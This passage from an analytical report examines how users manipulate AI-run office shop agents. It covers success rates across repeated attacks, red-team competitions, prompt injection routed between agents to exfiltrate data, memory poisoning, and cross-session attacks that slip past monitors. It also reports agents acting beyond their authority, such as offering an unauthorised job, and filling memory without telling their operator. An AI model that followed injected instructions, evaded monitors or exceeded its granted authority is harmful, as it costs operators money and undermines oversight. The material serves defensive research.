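Opus 4.5 differs most from the prediction. The attack success rate against it was 33.6% after ten attempts, fairly close to the 38% that independence predicts, but the next 90 attempts added much less than predicted. A simple explanation is that these attacks never worked on 37% of the targets and worked about 7.5% of the time on the other 63%. This would produce success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures of weak and strong targets would also fit.

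The 2026 results after 100 attempts are harder to interpret. Rounding alone widens the predicted range enough to include two of the three models, and Mythos 5 falls just below it. But the results are averages over 19 scenarios, which may differ greatly. If 1.9% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 in one scenario and none did in the other 18, the average success rate would be 0.1% after one attempt and 4.5% after 100, which is also close to the reported figures.

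An operator would need to know which explanation is right. A shop whose work resembled the one weak scenario would face a 74% chance of an exploit on the first day with 70 users, while the other shops would be safe from these attacks. An operator can't determine which kind of shop it has from an average across scenarios.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th.

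These figures also measure prompt injection by third parties, not manipulation by an agent's own users. Anthropic used to report the same benchmark's results for attacks by malicious users, which would be more relevant to a shop agent, but dropped them from this part of its system cards.

### Users improve and agents change

Users who compare notes may succeed more often per attempt. If the 70 users started with a 0.1% success rate per attempt and doubled it each week, the group's chance of at least one success in three weeks would be 97%, compared with 77% if the rate stayed the same. A test that uses the same 100 messages each time can't detect this improvement.

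The agent also changes as its notes, prices and unpaid credits build up, and the operator may replace the model, sometimes with one that is easier to attack. In Anthropic's browser tests, 5.9% of attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against the newer Mythos 5 without added safeguards. Updated safeguards stopped all the attacks on both models. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, safeguards and accumulated state, and may be out of date within weeks.

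### Two public competitions

Competitions can solve the problem of too few attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted it with support from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules.

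More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. The competition included 22 models and 44 scenarios, and participants succeeded against every model. In one scenario, they had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to charge $350 or more for a vial of insulin, when the legal maximum was $35. Attacks sent directly by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside data.

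The organisers later tested 19 models on a selection of the successful attacks. One attempt was enough to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. These rates are high partly because the attacks had already worked on at least one model, so they show how quickly an attacker can succeed by starting from other people's discoveries.

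The attacks often worked on other models too. Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One attack, which left a gap for whatever harmful task the attacker wanted, succeeded in 58% of scenarios with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with two models from other companies.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week successor in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's answer that anything had gone wrong. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

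The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the competition's models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Many old tactics may stop working when a strong model replaces a weak one, but many could still work when a weaker model replaces a strong one.

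Successful attacks didn't always work again, even on the same model. On the more resistant models, repeated attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time. At 50%, a colleague who copied a tactic would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts, so this unreliability would slow the spread of tactics but not prevent it.

It is less clear whether participants improved. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which doesn't suggest steady learning. But successes against several models increased suddenly, which Dziemian and colleagues link to participants finding an effective method and reusing it. The most widely used template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person made all 63 attacks that used it.

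Participants competed for money, so they had less reason to share a method than colleagues who want free snacks. Each attempt also started from the same prepared conversation and gave the agent only one turn to respond, so nobody could build on a credit that another participant had obtained the day before.

At 70 attempts a day, an office would take about 70 years to match the number of attempts in the 2025 competition. But the competitions don't recreate a group that shares one agent and its accumulated state.

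According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held a round of the newer competition in the first quarter of 2026 and more in April, June, July and August. Regular rounds keep the attacks up to date, but the organisers planned new scenarios for each one, so the series doesn't follow one agent and its users over time.

### Testers who adapt

A tester can also adapt to the agent's answers instead of sending a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them.

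*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* adaptive attempts succeeds, which suits such tests. An operator could calculate this share for several values of *k* to see how quickly resistance falls. It wouldn't show what happens after the first success, when other users start copying it.

The number of broken scenarios can also rise while the success rate per attempt falls. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice, to make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded and Shade broke 8 scenarios. With extra safeguards, 0.41% succeeded but Shade broke 11. Anthropic attributes the increase to chance. Even so, the number of broken scenarios matters more to an operator whose users copy each other, because those users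 may need only one success in each.

Anthropic's newer benchmark results exclude any model that participants had attacked in the competitions, because those models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but an agent that has served the same office for two months is more like the excluded models, because its users have had time to tailor their tactics to it.

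### When the one-off test is harder

The case for longer tests assumes that ordinary users often try to exploit the agent and are reasonably good at it. If not, a short test by experts may be tougher than months of real use. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Who tries | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers as skilled as the users | 0.1% | 100 | 10% |
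| 70 users, once a day for three weeks | 0.1% | 1,470 | 77% |
| The same users, halving their attempts each week | 0.1% | About 858 | 58% |
| Only three of the users, once a day | 0.1% | 63 | 6% |
| Expert testers | 1% | 100 | 63% |

The last row has some support. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Those participants had seen the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

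People invited to break an agent, or offered a prize for doing it, will also try harder than someone who only wants a drink. The office shops and the newsroom had the same problem. Interest fades too, as it did at Anthropic. If the 70 users kept halving their attempts, their chance of ever succeeding would level off at about 62%.

In Anthropic's adaptive tests, the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent and are more likely to be caught if they keep trying. This is a good argument about strangers, but it is weaker for colleagues, who deal with the same agent every day and can ask for a discount repeatedly without looking suspicious.

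A longer test is still needed despite these objections, because nobody knows how often uninvited users try to exploit the agent or how skilled they become. But the objections do mean that an operator shouldn't multiply the number of staff by the number of days and treat the result as a forecast.

### A study that could isolate the effect

The two-week laboratory study of persistent agents couldn't separate the effects of sharing, memory and individual skill. An experimenter could do so with 24 groups of 20 people, each using its own copy of the same shop agent for six weeks. A random draw would assign six groups to each of four versions:

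| | Agent keeps its memory | Agent's memory resets every night |
|---|---|---|
| **Users share a channel** | Sharing and accumulation | Sharing only |
| **Users have private conversations** | Accumulation only | Neither |

Suppose the shops lose an average of $2 per user with neither sharing nor accumulation, $8 with sharing only, $4 with accumulation only and $20 with both. Sharing alone adds $6 and accumulation alone adds $2, so the loss with both would be $10 if their effects added up. The other $10 would come from the combination, for example when users tell each other about a credit offer that the agent still honours.

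A nightly reset would have to restore prices and credits as well as notes, or some accumulated state would survive. The experimenter could pay out honest customers' balances before each reset so that they don't lose money. All groups would use the same model and instructions, except for repairs.

Colleagues could still share tactics at lunch even if their conversations with the agent were private. The experimenter could recruit strangers for all 24 groups and give half of the groups a channel where members can talk, though strangers may share tactics less readily than colleagues. A smaller second study with existing teams could check whether they do.

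Participants would keep whatever they bought or otherwise obtained, and nobody would offer them a prize for breaking the agent. They would know that researchers were studying an AI-run shop and recording their conversations. The experimenter could add six groups and ask them to attack the agent, to measure how much such an invitation exaggerates hostility.

Before the shops open, expert testers would get a fixed number of attempts to exploit an identical agent. The experimenter would keep the testers' findings secret and leave the flaws in place. At the end, the experimenter would identify the users' tactics that cost the shops money but that the testers had missed, and the testers' tactics that no user had tried.

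The study would need four main measures.

| Measure | How to record it | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first success | Days and attempts until a tactic first causes a loss | Some groups never succeed; they count as "more than six weeks" and stay in the analysis |
| Time to copying | Time from the first success until a second person uses the tactic, and until half the group has | Two people may find it separately; private groups show how often this happens |
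| Loss per user | Value obtained beyond what the operator would have allowed, from payment and stock records | People disagree about discounts; judges shouldn't know which version a group had |
| Recurrence after a repair | Share of groups in which losses return | The old tactic may work in new wording, or users may switch to another |

Copying can't begin until someone has found a tactic, and some groups might find none. So in the fourth week, the experimenter could teach the same working tactic to one person in every group, much as Vaid planted cheats among AI agents. A week later, the experimenter would make the same repair in every shop. This would give every group the same starting point for measuring copying and recurrence, while the first three weeks would show how users discover tactics on their own.

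The experimenter should also record every attempt the agent refuses. If losses fall in the fifth week, the number of attempts would show whether the agent had become harder to fool or the users had lost interest. The success rate would show whether users were getting better at manipulation or just trying more often.

The 480 participants provide less information than 480 independent people would, because one discovery can affect all 20 people in a group. If the correlation between losses within a group were 0.3, each group would provide only as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three, independent people, and all 24 groups together as much as about 72. The test could still detect a large effect. If users exploited the agent in 10 of the 12 groups with a channel and in 4 of the 12 without one, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 4% of the time.

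Simulated users would be much cheaper, but the results would show how language models learn from each other, and people may get bored sooner than models do or trust each other more. Simulations could still help the experimenter choose how long to run the study and check that the records capture every loss.

A single operator can't run 24 shops, but it can use parts of the design. It could leave a test shop open to staff for several weeks, count refused attempts as well as successes, and retry every tactic that has ever worked after each change to the model, instructions or tools. If an old tactic still works half the time, seven independent attempts have a 99% chance of revealing it.

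## Which limits hold after the agent has been persuaded?

A customer who keeps trying will probably convince an agent of something false eventually. The loss then depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can set any price can give away the shop's entire stock because of one false story, but if the checkout software rejects prices below cost, the customer gets a discount at most.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as retail agents against a simulated customer who changed tactics after each refusal. Each agent's written policy explicitly banned what the customer wanted, but the agents still failed in 39% of conversations on average. When the customer first made an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation, failures rose to 56%. Repeating the policy just before the attack made no difference for the two models tested this way. The higher failure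 rate after an honest request is a concern for an office shop, where nearly every customer has a history of honest purchases.

### The agent proposes and software decides

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent can only propose actions. A separate program checks each proposal and holds the passwords needed to carry it out. A customer who persuades the agent still cannot talk to that program.

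*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a customer in a simulated shop who demands a refund to a PayPal account they did not use for the order and threatens to complain. The software checks the account against the order's recorded payment method and blocks the refund.

Ali and colleagues also tested their checks on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and attacks. The checks blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. But the researchers replayed prepared actions without a live model, so the test didn't measure how an agent or a stubborn customer would react to a refusal. The checks also accepted any payment destination that the user named, which would be a mistake in a shop where the user may be lying.

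In *TACT-Bench*, software checks based on the shop's records reduced unauthorised actions from 17.3% of conversations to 8.4%. The overall failure rate fell less, from 39% to 31%, because it also includes honest requests that the agent did not complete. Such checks can miss violations that appear only in the conversation, such as the agent acting without the customer's confirmation.

### Caps, price floors and payment

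A cap limits how much the agent can give away, whatever tactics users try. Suppose each of 70 users can get at most $5 a week in discounts, refunds and unpaid credit. Together they could still take $350 a week, or $2,100 in six weeks. A shared cap of $100 a week would reduce the six-week total to $600. The cap has to cover discounts, refunds and credit together, or users can switch from one to another. The main drawback of a shared cap is that a few persistent users can use it up, and then a customer with a faulty item has to wait for a human.

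A price floor makes the checkout reject any price below the item's recorded cost plus a minimum margin. With a 10% margin, a drink that cost $1.20 could not sell for less than $1.32. In the second phase, Anthropic showed its shop agent the items' costs, but the agent could ignore them.

The recorded cost has to come from an invoice or a supplier's quote, since a customer could otherwise persuade the agent to lower it too. A strict price floor also stops the shop from selling sandwiches below cost on their last day, unless the operator marks them as exceptions. The floor can't stop anyone from taking food out of an unlocked fridge like the one in the newsroom.

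Requiring payment in advance protects the shop from customers who order something and never pay. Anthropic's agent could send payment links for this purpose. But a customer who persuades the agent to sell a MacBook for $5 can pay the $5 in advance, so the rule works only with a price floor. Similarly, the software should issue no more store credit than the money it has received. In the happy hour, this would have limited the $50,000 credit to $1,000, issued only after the $1,000 had arrived.

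None of these limits covers what the agent says. When an Anthropic employee reported thefts from the fridge, the agent offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague had to point out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone. Software can block the wage payments, but the operator still has to deal with a person who believes they were hired.

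### Human approval above a threshold

A human reviewer can catch a bad deal that no rule covers, as when a human check stopped the $5 MacBooks. But if only transactions above $50 need approval, a group can make many smaller requests, as refund fraudsters can with small claims. The threshold should also apply to running totals, such as the total per product or per week.

Approval becomes less reliable when people get too many requests. *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at NIST, the US standards agency, warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" just to keep work moving. It compares this to attacks in which the attacker sends login prompts until the victim accepts one.

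Software can reduce approval requests by tracking where information came from and asking a human only when an action would break a rule. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that did this needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals for the same share of completed tasks. *Flowsh* (2026), which keeps source labels on files from one session to the next, needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-type task than a simpler system. That result assumes the human always decides correctly, and fatigue makes this less likely.

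### Who can change the rules?

The operator can list the accounts allowed to change prices or announce a free day, and have the software check each request against the list. A document would then have no effect on prices or free days until someone with an authorised account entered its contents.

The check has to use the account's permanent ID, because users can change their display names. The agent Ash caught an impostor this way in one channel but accepted the same person in another. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. Having the software that changes prices do the check would be safer, since a user might persuade the agent to ignore its instructions.

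Ali and colleagues found that signed credentials blocked every simulated request that used a forged credential or one taken from another request. However, the prototype kept no record of used credentials, so it would have accepted an exact copy of an earlier valid request. A manager's approval of one free day should therefore work only once. Requiring a manager to log in also carries risks, because a manager who loses access can't change anything until someone restores it, and a thief with the manager's account can make any change the manager could.

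Official guidance covers part of this problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, proposes work on identifying agents, limiting their rights, linking them to the people they act for, and recording their actions and the sources of their data. A later NIST post recommends giving each agent its own short-lived, narrowly limited credentials.

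NIST has not finished a guide to agent identity and authorization. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, is still open for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) The project will start with agents inside organisations and may cover public-facing ones later. It mainly covers how to identify an agent and control what it may access, but a shop also has to know which customer is talking to the agent.

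According to the documentation for OpenClaw, the software behind Ash, each gateway (the program that connects agents to chat services) is meant to have one trusted operator. A gateway does not protect users of a shared agent from each other's attacks. For users who don't trust each other, the documentation recommends separate gateways and credentials, ideally on separate computers or system accounts. OpenClaw also offers lists of permitted contacts and separate sessions for private messages. A shop could follow this advice by giving each customer a separate agent and keeping stock and prices in one shared program with strict rules.

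### Separate, labelled and temporary memories

If the agent keeps separate notes for each user, a false claim from one customer can't come up when the agent searches its notes to help another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes tests with simulated users in which keeping separate stores, or checking who owned each entry, stopped one user's information from reaching another. Those tests covered leaks of private information, not deliberately planted falsehoods.

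Separation also keeps out useful information, such as one customer's true report that the staff fridge has free drinks. *MemPoison* points out that separation doesn't stop an attacker from putting false information in a web page, email or shared document that the victim asks the agent to read.

Where users do share a memory, each entry can record who supplied the claim, through which account, whether anyone checked it and when it expires. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) argues that detecting false memories from outside sources requires such a record. A claim about a discount might expire after a week, while a drink preference could last for months. Someone who planted a false discount would then have to repeat the claim every week, which would give the operator more chances to notice. However, honest customers would also have to repeat themselves.

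Memory needs a size limit as well. In another test by her team, Natalie Shapira asked two agents to remember every conversation with her, and both kept adding to a file without telling their operator. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working properly.

A periodic memory reset removes false notes that nobody has found, but an empty memory may be easier to manipulate. *MemoryDojo* found that planted memories had less effect once an agent had built up ordinary conversation history, apparently because each search had more entries to draw from. Restoring a checked copy of the memory would therefore make more sense than wiping it. Orders and payments should stay in a separate database so that a reset doesn't erase the record of what the shop owes honest customers.

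### CaMeL: planning before reading

Some designs prevent untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works and extend it to groups of agents:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order.
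2. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, and extracts or summarises information. It has no access to tools that could do harm.
3. Separate software runs the program. It tracks which values came from untrusted text and can block an action if the operator's rules forbid using those values for it.

An email that tells the agent to send money elsewhere can therefore change a summary but can't add a payment to the plan.

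Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. They asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and hid in the database an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first agents ignored the instruction. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the outside address. The newsroom's forged papers reached the CEO agent in a similar way, through the shop agent.

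The multi-CaMeL extension uses two channels between agents. One carries instructions, and the software rejects any instruction that contains information from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 test cases per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
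| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The newer models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so its benefit is clearest for older models. The public competitions showed that the newer models are still vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step when the data required one.

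CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which a shop can't do. An operator would have to write the plan in advance and treat the customer's message as untrusted data. The plan might be to identify the item, look up its cost, calculate a price, take payment and place the order. A customer could then choose the item but not add a step that makes everything free. But if the plan included refunds for damaged goods, a customer could still get one by lying about the damage. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

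### Nine measures against four tactics

The table applies each measure to the newsroom's forged board papers and invented company rule, the happy hour's cheap store credit, and a false note that another user planted about a discount. "E" marks answers supported by evidence from a similar case, and "R" marks answers based on reasoning alone.

| Measure | Forged board papers | Invented company rule | Cheap store credit | Planted false memory |
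|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cap | Limits the loss (R) | Limits the loss (R) | Limits the loss (R) | Limits the loss (R) |
| Price floor | Stops free sales (R) | Stops free sales (R) | Works only if it covers credit (R) | Stops sales below cost (R) |
| Payment before ordering | No help if the price is zero (R) | No help if the price is zero (R) | Stops customers paying for credit with credit (R) | Little help (R) |
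| Authority by login | Stops it (E) | Stops it (R) | Helps only if new offers need authority (R) | Helps only if the note claims authority (R) |
| Human approval above a threshold | Stops large losses (E) | Stops large losses (R) | Stops large credits (R) | Misses small discounts (R) |
| Separate memory | No help (R) | No help (R) | No help (R) | Stops the direct route (E) |
| Source and expiry date | Shows that a customer supplied the papers (R) | Shows that a customer supplied the rule (R) | Ends the offer sooner (R) | Helps if the source is correct (E) |
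| Periodic reset | Users can try again (R) | Users can try again (R) | Leaves credit in the payment records (R) | Removes it until someone plants it again (R) |
| Plan fixed in advance | Stops unplanned actions (R) | Stops unplanned actions (R) | Stops it unless the plan allows such offers (R) | Stops unplanned actions but not false facts (R) |

Only four of the 36 answers have supporting evidence, and none of it comes from a test of the exact tactic. The answer about logins relies on Ash's detection of a false display name and the credential tests by Ali and colleagues. The answer about human approval relies on the MacBook order, which also began with false authority. The answer about separate memory relies on the tests of private leaks, and the one about recorded sources relies on the experiment in which naming a login's owner almost eliminated misuse.

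A shared cap is the only measure that limits the loss from all four tactics. To set one, the operator only has to decide how much the shop can afford to lose, without predicting how users will cheat.

### Why a second agent is a weak check

Suppose a false claim fools the shop agent 10% of the time. If a second agent were equally easy to fool but made its mistakes independently, the claim would fool both 1% of the time. If the second agent accepted 80% of the claims that had fooled the first, the claim would fool both 8% of the time, which is not much lower than the 10% with one agent.

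Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic says its CEO agent shared many of the shop agent's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The agents Doug and Mira, which also shared a model, both accepted confirmation from the very account that might have been stolen. One of them called their agreement "good redundancy".

A stronger model looks more promising as a checker than one chosen only because it might make different mistakes. In the competition of early 2026, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too, but attacks that worked on one of the weaker models never worked on the most resistant one.

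A checker with a narrower role than the CEO agent's may help more. The CEO agent also set sales targets, discussed strategy and heard the shop agent's arguments for exceptions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes a checker that only reads the conversation and compares each proposed change with the written policy and a checklist. In *TACT-Bench*, a version of it reduced unauthorised actions from 17.3% to 6.6%, slightly better than the software checks. But it still reads the customer's messages, so a customer may be able to persuade it too.

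Anthropic put a separate agent, which did no checking, in charge of custom clothing and gifts. The agent made a decent profit on many of these items, which Anthropic credits partly to the clear division of work. This is evidence that specialised agents can run a business better, but not that they are harder to manipulate.

### Do tight limits make the agent useless?

An agent that can't lower a price, give a refund or remember a customer is not much better than an ordinary vending machine. Anthropic itself warns that guardrails could become restrictive enough to limit what the models can earn.

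Weeks with losses became rare at Anthropic's own shop even though the agent had to research every quote, which suggests that a shop can afford moderate limits. Anthropic did not report how many sales it lost to the higher prices and longer waits, and it changed several other things at the same time. None of the office shops appears to have tested a strict cap or price floor enforced by software.

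Software checks that apply simple rules about records may interfere less with honest customers than a second model that judges the conversation does. Hashemi Rad and colleagues scored each agent on whether it both refused the banned request and completed related honest ones. The software checks raised this score for all six models, by 8.6 points on average. The checker that read the conversation raised it by only 2.0 points on average and lowered it slightly for two of the six, even though it blocked more unauthorised actions.

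A cap can also give the agent more freedom. An operator who knows that the shop can't lose more than $100 a week can let the agent refund a stale sandwich without asking anyone. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and the operator can treat those refunds as a cost of doing business.

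## Can an operator notice and respond faster than a tactic spreads?

Suppose one person uses a tactic on the first day, and the number of daily uses doubles as it spreads to others. It will have been used 3 times after two days and 31 times after five. If each use costs the shop $20, responding after two days limits the loss to $60, while responding after five lets it reach $620. At this stage, responding one day sooner would save $320, about as much as a safeguard that stopped half of the 31 uses, which would save about $310.

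Responding quickly matters less once everyone knows the tactic. If the number of users doubled daily from one person, everyone in an office of 70 would be using the tactic from the eighth day. If each user used it once a day, they would have used it 617 times after two weeks, and responding a day sooner would prevent only 70 of those uses, or 11%. If the tactic works only once per person, blocking it after everyone has used it prevents nothing. Daily doubling is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how fast a tactic spreads through an office.

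### From the first sign to the clean-up

Suppose staff learn that the agent refunds any drink they describe as warm. The operator then has six things to do:

1. **Detect the problem.** Refunds rise, or somebody mentions the trick.
2. **Confirm it.** Someone reads a few of the conversations and checks the fridge. If the fridge is broken, the customers are telling the truth.
3. **Block the tactic.** The operator stops the agent from refunding warm drinks without human approval.
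4. **Check that the block works.** Someone tries the old request and several new versions on a copy of the agent with the same memory.
5. **Watch for displacement.** The operator tracks all refunds, discounts and credits for some weeks, in case the drinks are now "flat".
6. **Undo the lingering effects.** The operator deletes any note that warm drinks qualify for refunds, cancels credits that nobody paid for, and decides which promises to honour.

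Response time covers only the first three steps, and detection can take up nearly all of that time. Meta took 44 days to discover that attackers were using its support assistant and switched the tool off the day it found out, so a faster repair would have made almost no difference.

The first block can also be crude. Sending every refund request for a warm drink to a human takes minutes to set up and works whatever story the customer tells. Honest customers wait longer for their money, so the operator should replace the block with something more precise once there is time.

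The clean-up also has to cover summaries. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that attackers may place instructions early in a conversation so that the instructions survive when the agent summarizes it.

### What monitors miss when they judge each conversation alone

In 2025, Andon Labs had few enough shops that its staff could read almost every customer conversation. They could not read all the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other as well, so they added two automated checks.

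Monitoring agents ran alongside the shop agents and reported obvious problems immediately. To save money, each read only a short window of messages, and the windows overlapped to keep closely related messages together. From time to time, a reasoning model also read the full history in much longer overlapping pieces.

Suppose each short window holds 20 messages and shares 10 with the next. Any exchange of up to 11 messages then fits inside at least one window, but the newsroom's story of more than 140 messages would not fit in any. Andon Labs also found that its short-window monitors often could not verify whether an agent's statement was true because they lacked context.

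The long review can catch a story that builds up slowly, but it comes later. If Andon Labs ran it weekly, a tactic used once on the first day and twice as often each day after that could reach 127 uses before the review began.

Both checks looked for misbehaviour by the agent, so they could miss a customer's lie if the agent responded to it reasonably. Backlund told Latent Space that by 2026 people skimmed the logs, models read them occasionally, and the company was "probably missing some things". Having all the messages in Slack helped.

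Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested monitors on 26 types of attack spread over several sessions. In one, the attacker makes four requests that could each be ordinary work: the agent lists files in the first session, reads a settings file in the second, summarises the passwords in the third and sends out a "report" in the fourth.

One monitor judged each session separately, and another read all the messages at once. Both lost about half of their ability to detect attacks in a harder test, where no attack could be recognized from a single session. The second monitor did so even though all the messages fit easily into its context window. A third monitor, which passed only the 50 most suspicious fragments from across all sessions to the same model, was the only one that still worked well in the harder test.

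The experiment was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models, but it suggests that giving a monitor more text is not enough. Reading everything also created a new weakness, because messages from different sessions that were harmless on their own could combine into an instruction that manipulated the monitor.

These attacks came from one person. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) also looks for a single attacker behind scattered sessions, using writing style, timing and recurring patterns of tool use. Colleagues who retell a tactic in their own words would not share a writing style, but the agent might still use the same tools in the same order for each of them. An operator of an office shop could therefore learn more by comparing the agent's actions, such as five refunds for warm drinks in a week, than by comparing how customers wrote.

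### How quickly can a safeguard learn a new tactic?

Most research on fast repair concerns jailbreaks and other harmful requests, and uses a separate model to screen messages. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations per method, and the researchers trained the screening model on these variations.

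This reduced the success rate of the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variants by a factor of more than 15. Training without the generated variations reduced the average success rate only to 12%, compared with about 1.3% when all of them were used. Filters that matched particular text patterns also stopped the original methods well, but they were less effective against new variants. A colleague who rewords a tactic would similarly have a better chance of getting past a list of banned phrases.

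The models in that study are now old, and the study assumed that someone could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for instructions to make a weapon but much less so for a refund, because a conversation with a liar can look exactly like one with an honest customer.

A year later, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) described a system meant to detect new attacks automatically. The system measures how far a message is from the examples it was trained on, and updates itself when it finds an unfamiliar one. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack.

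Messages that manipulate a shop agent are often familiar in this sense. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from real traffic. It adapted to four but never reacted to the other two, both kinds of misinformation, because the messages read like ordinary text.

Ming and colleagues' system has updated a commercial safeguard from the security company Sangfor since April 2026. Staff take about two hours to confirm and describe a new threat. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours and check them in three, and training takes another six. An update takes about 16 hours in total, or 24 if the new version needs further correction, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work.

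In the doubling example, suppose an operator confirms a tactic after two days, when people have used it 3 times. A repair that takes one more day would end the spread at 7 uses, and one that takes four more days would end it at 63.

However, Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples to start. If the operator had to collect them from users, that would take five days, and most of the advantage would be gone by then. Staff could write some, and Sangfor also gets examples from its own red teaming, security forums and new research.

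A repair can help honest users too. Sangfor's original safeguard caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but only because it treated nearly all role-play as suspicious, and it also blocked 67% of the harmless requests. The updated version caught just as many harmful requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones. Its training included many harmless role-play requests, so it could not succeed by rejecting all role-play.

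The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training text, and staff took over. Before releasing a version, it checks that performance on earlier threats has not dropped by more than five points. It also retrains from the same base model every time, so staff can discard a bad update completely.

Two limits matter for a shop. The system examines only single requests or exchanges, so it could not follow a story told over a hundred messages. A human also has to confirm every threat. Ming and colleagues keep this step on purpose because it makes the system harder to poison. Without it, a group of customers could report honest requests as attacks until the safeguard learned to block such requests.

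A defense can update itself from published sources without human help. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new research on jailbreaks at an interval the operator chooses, such as a week or a month, and adds what it finds to its knowledge. This could protect a shop from tactics that arrive from outside, but it would not help much against one that the shop's own users invented and no researcher has written about.

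For many shop tactics, retraining is also slower than changing the software. If customers use forged documents to get free snacks, the operator can update the software that same afternoon to require a manager's login.

### Banning linked accounts

AI companies face much larger groups than any office does, and their recent reports describe how those groups react. The clearest cases concern distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical request was for careful data analysis, and it became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

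Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and coordinated timing, much as retailers link refund claims. Banning accounts one at a time did little because new ones replaced them.

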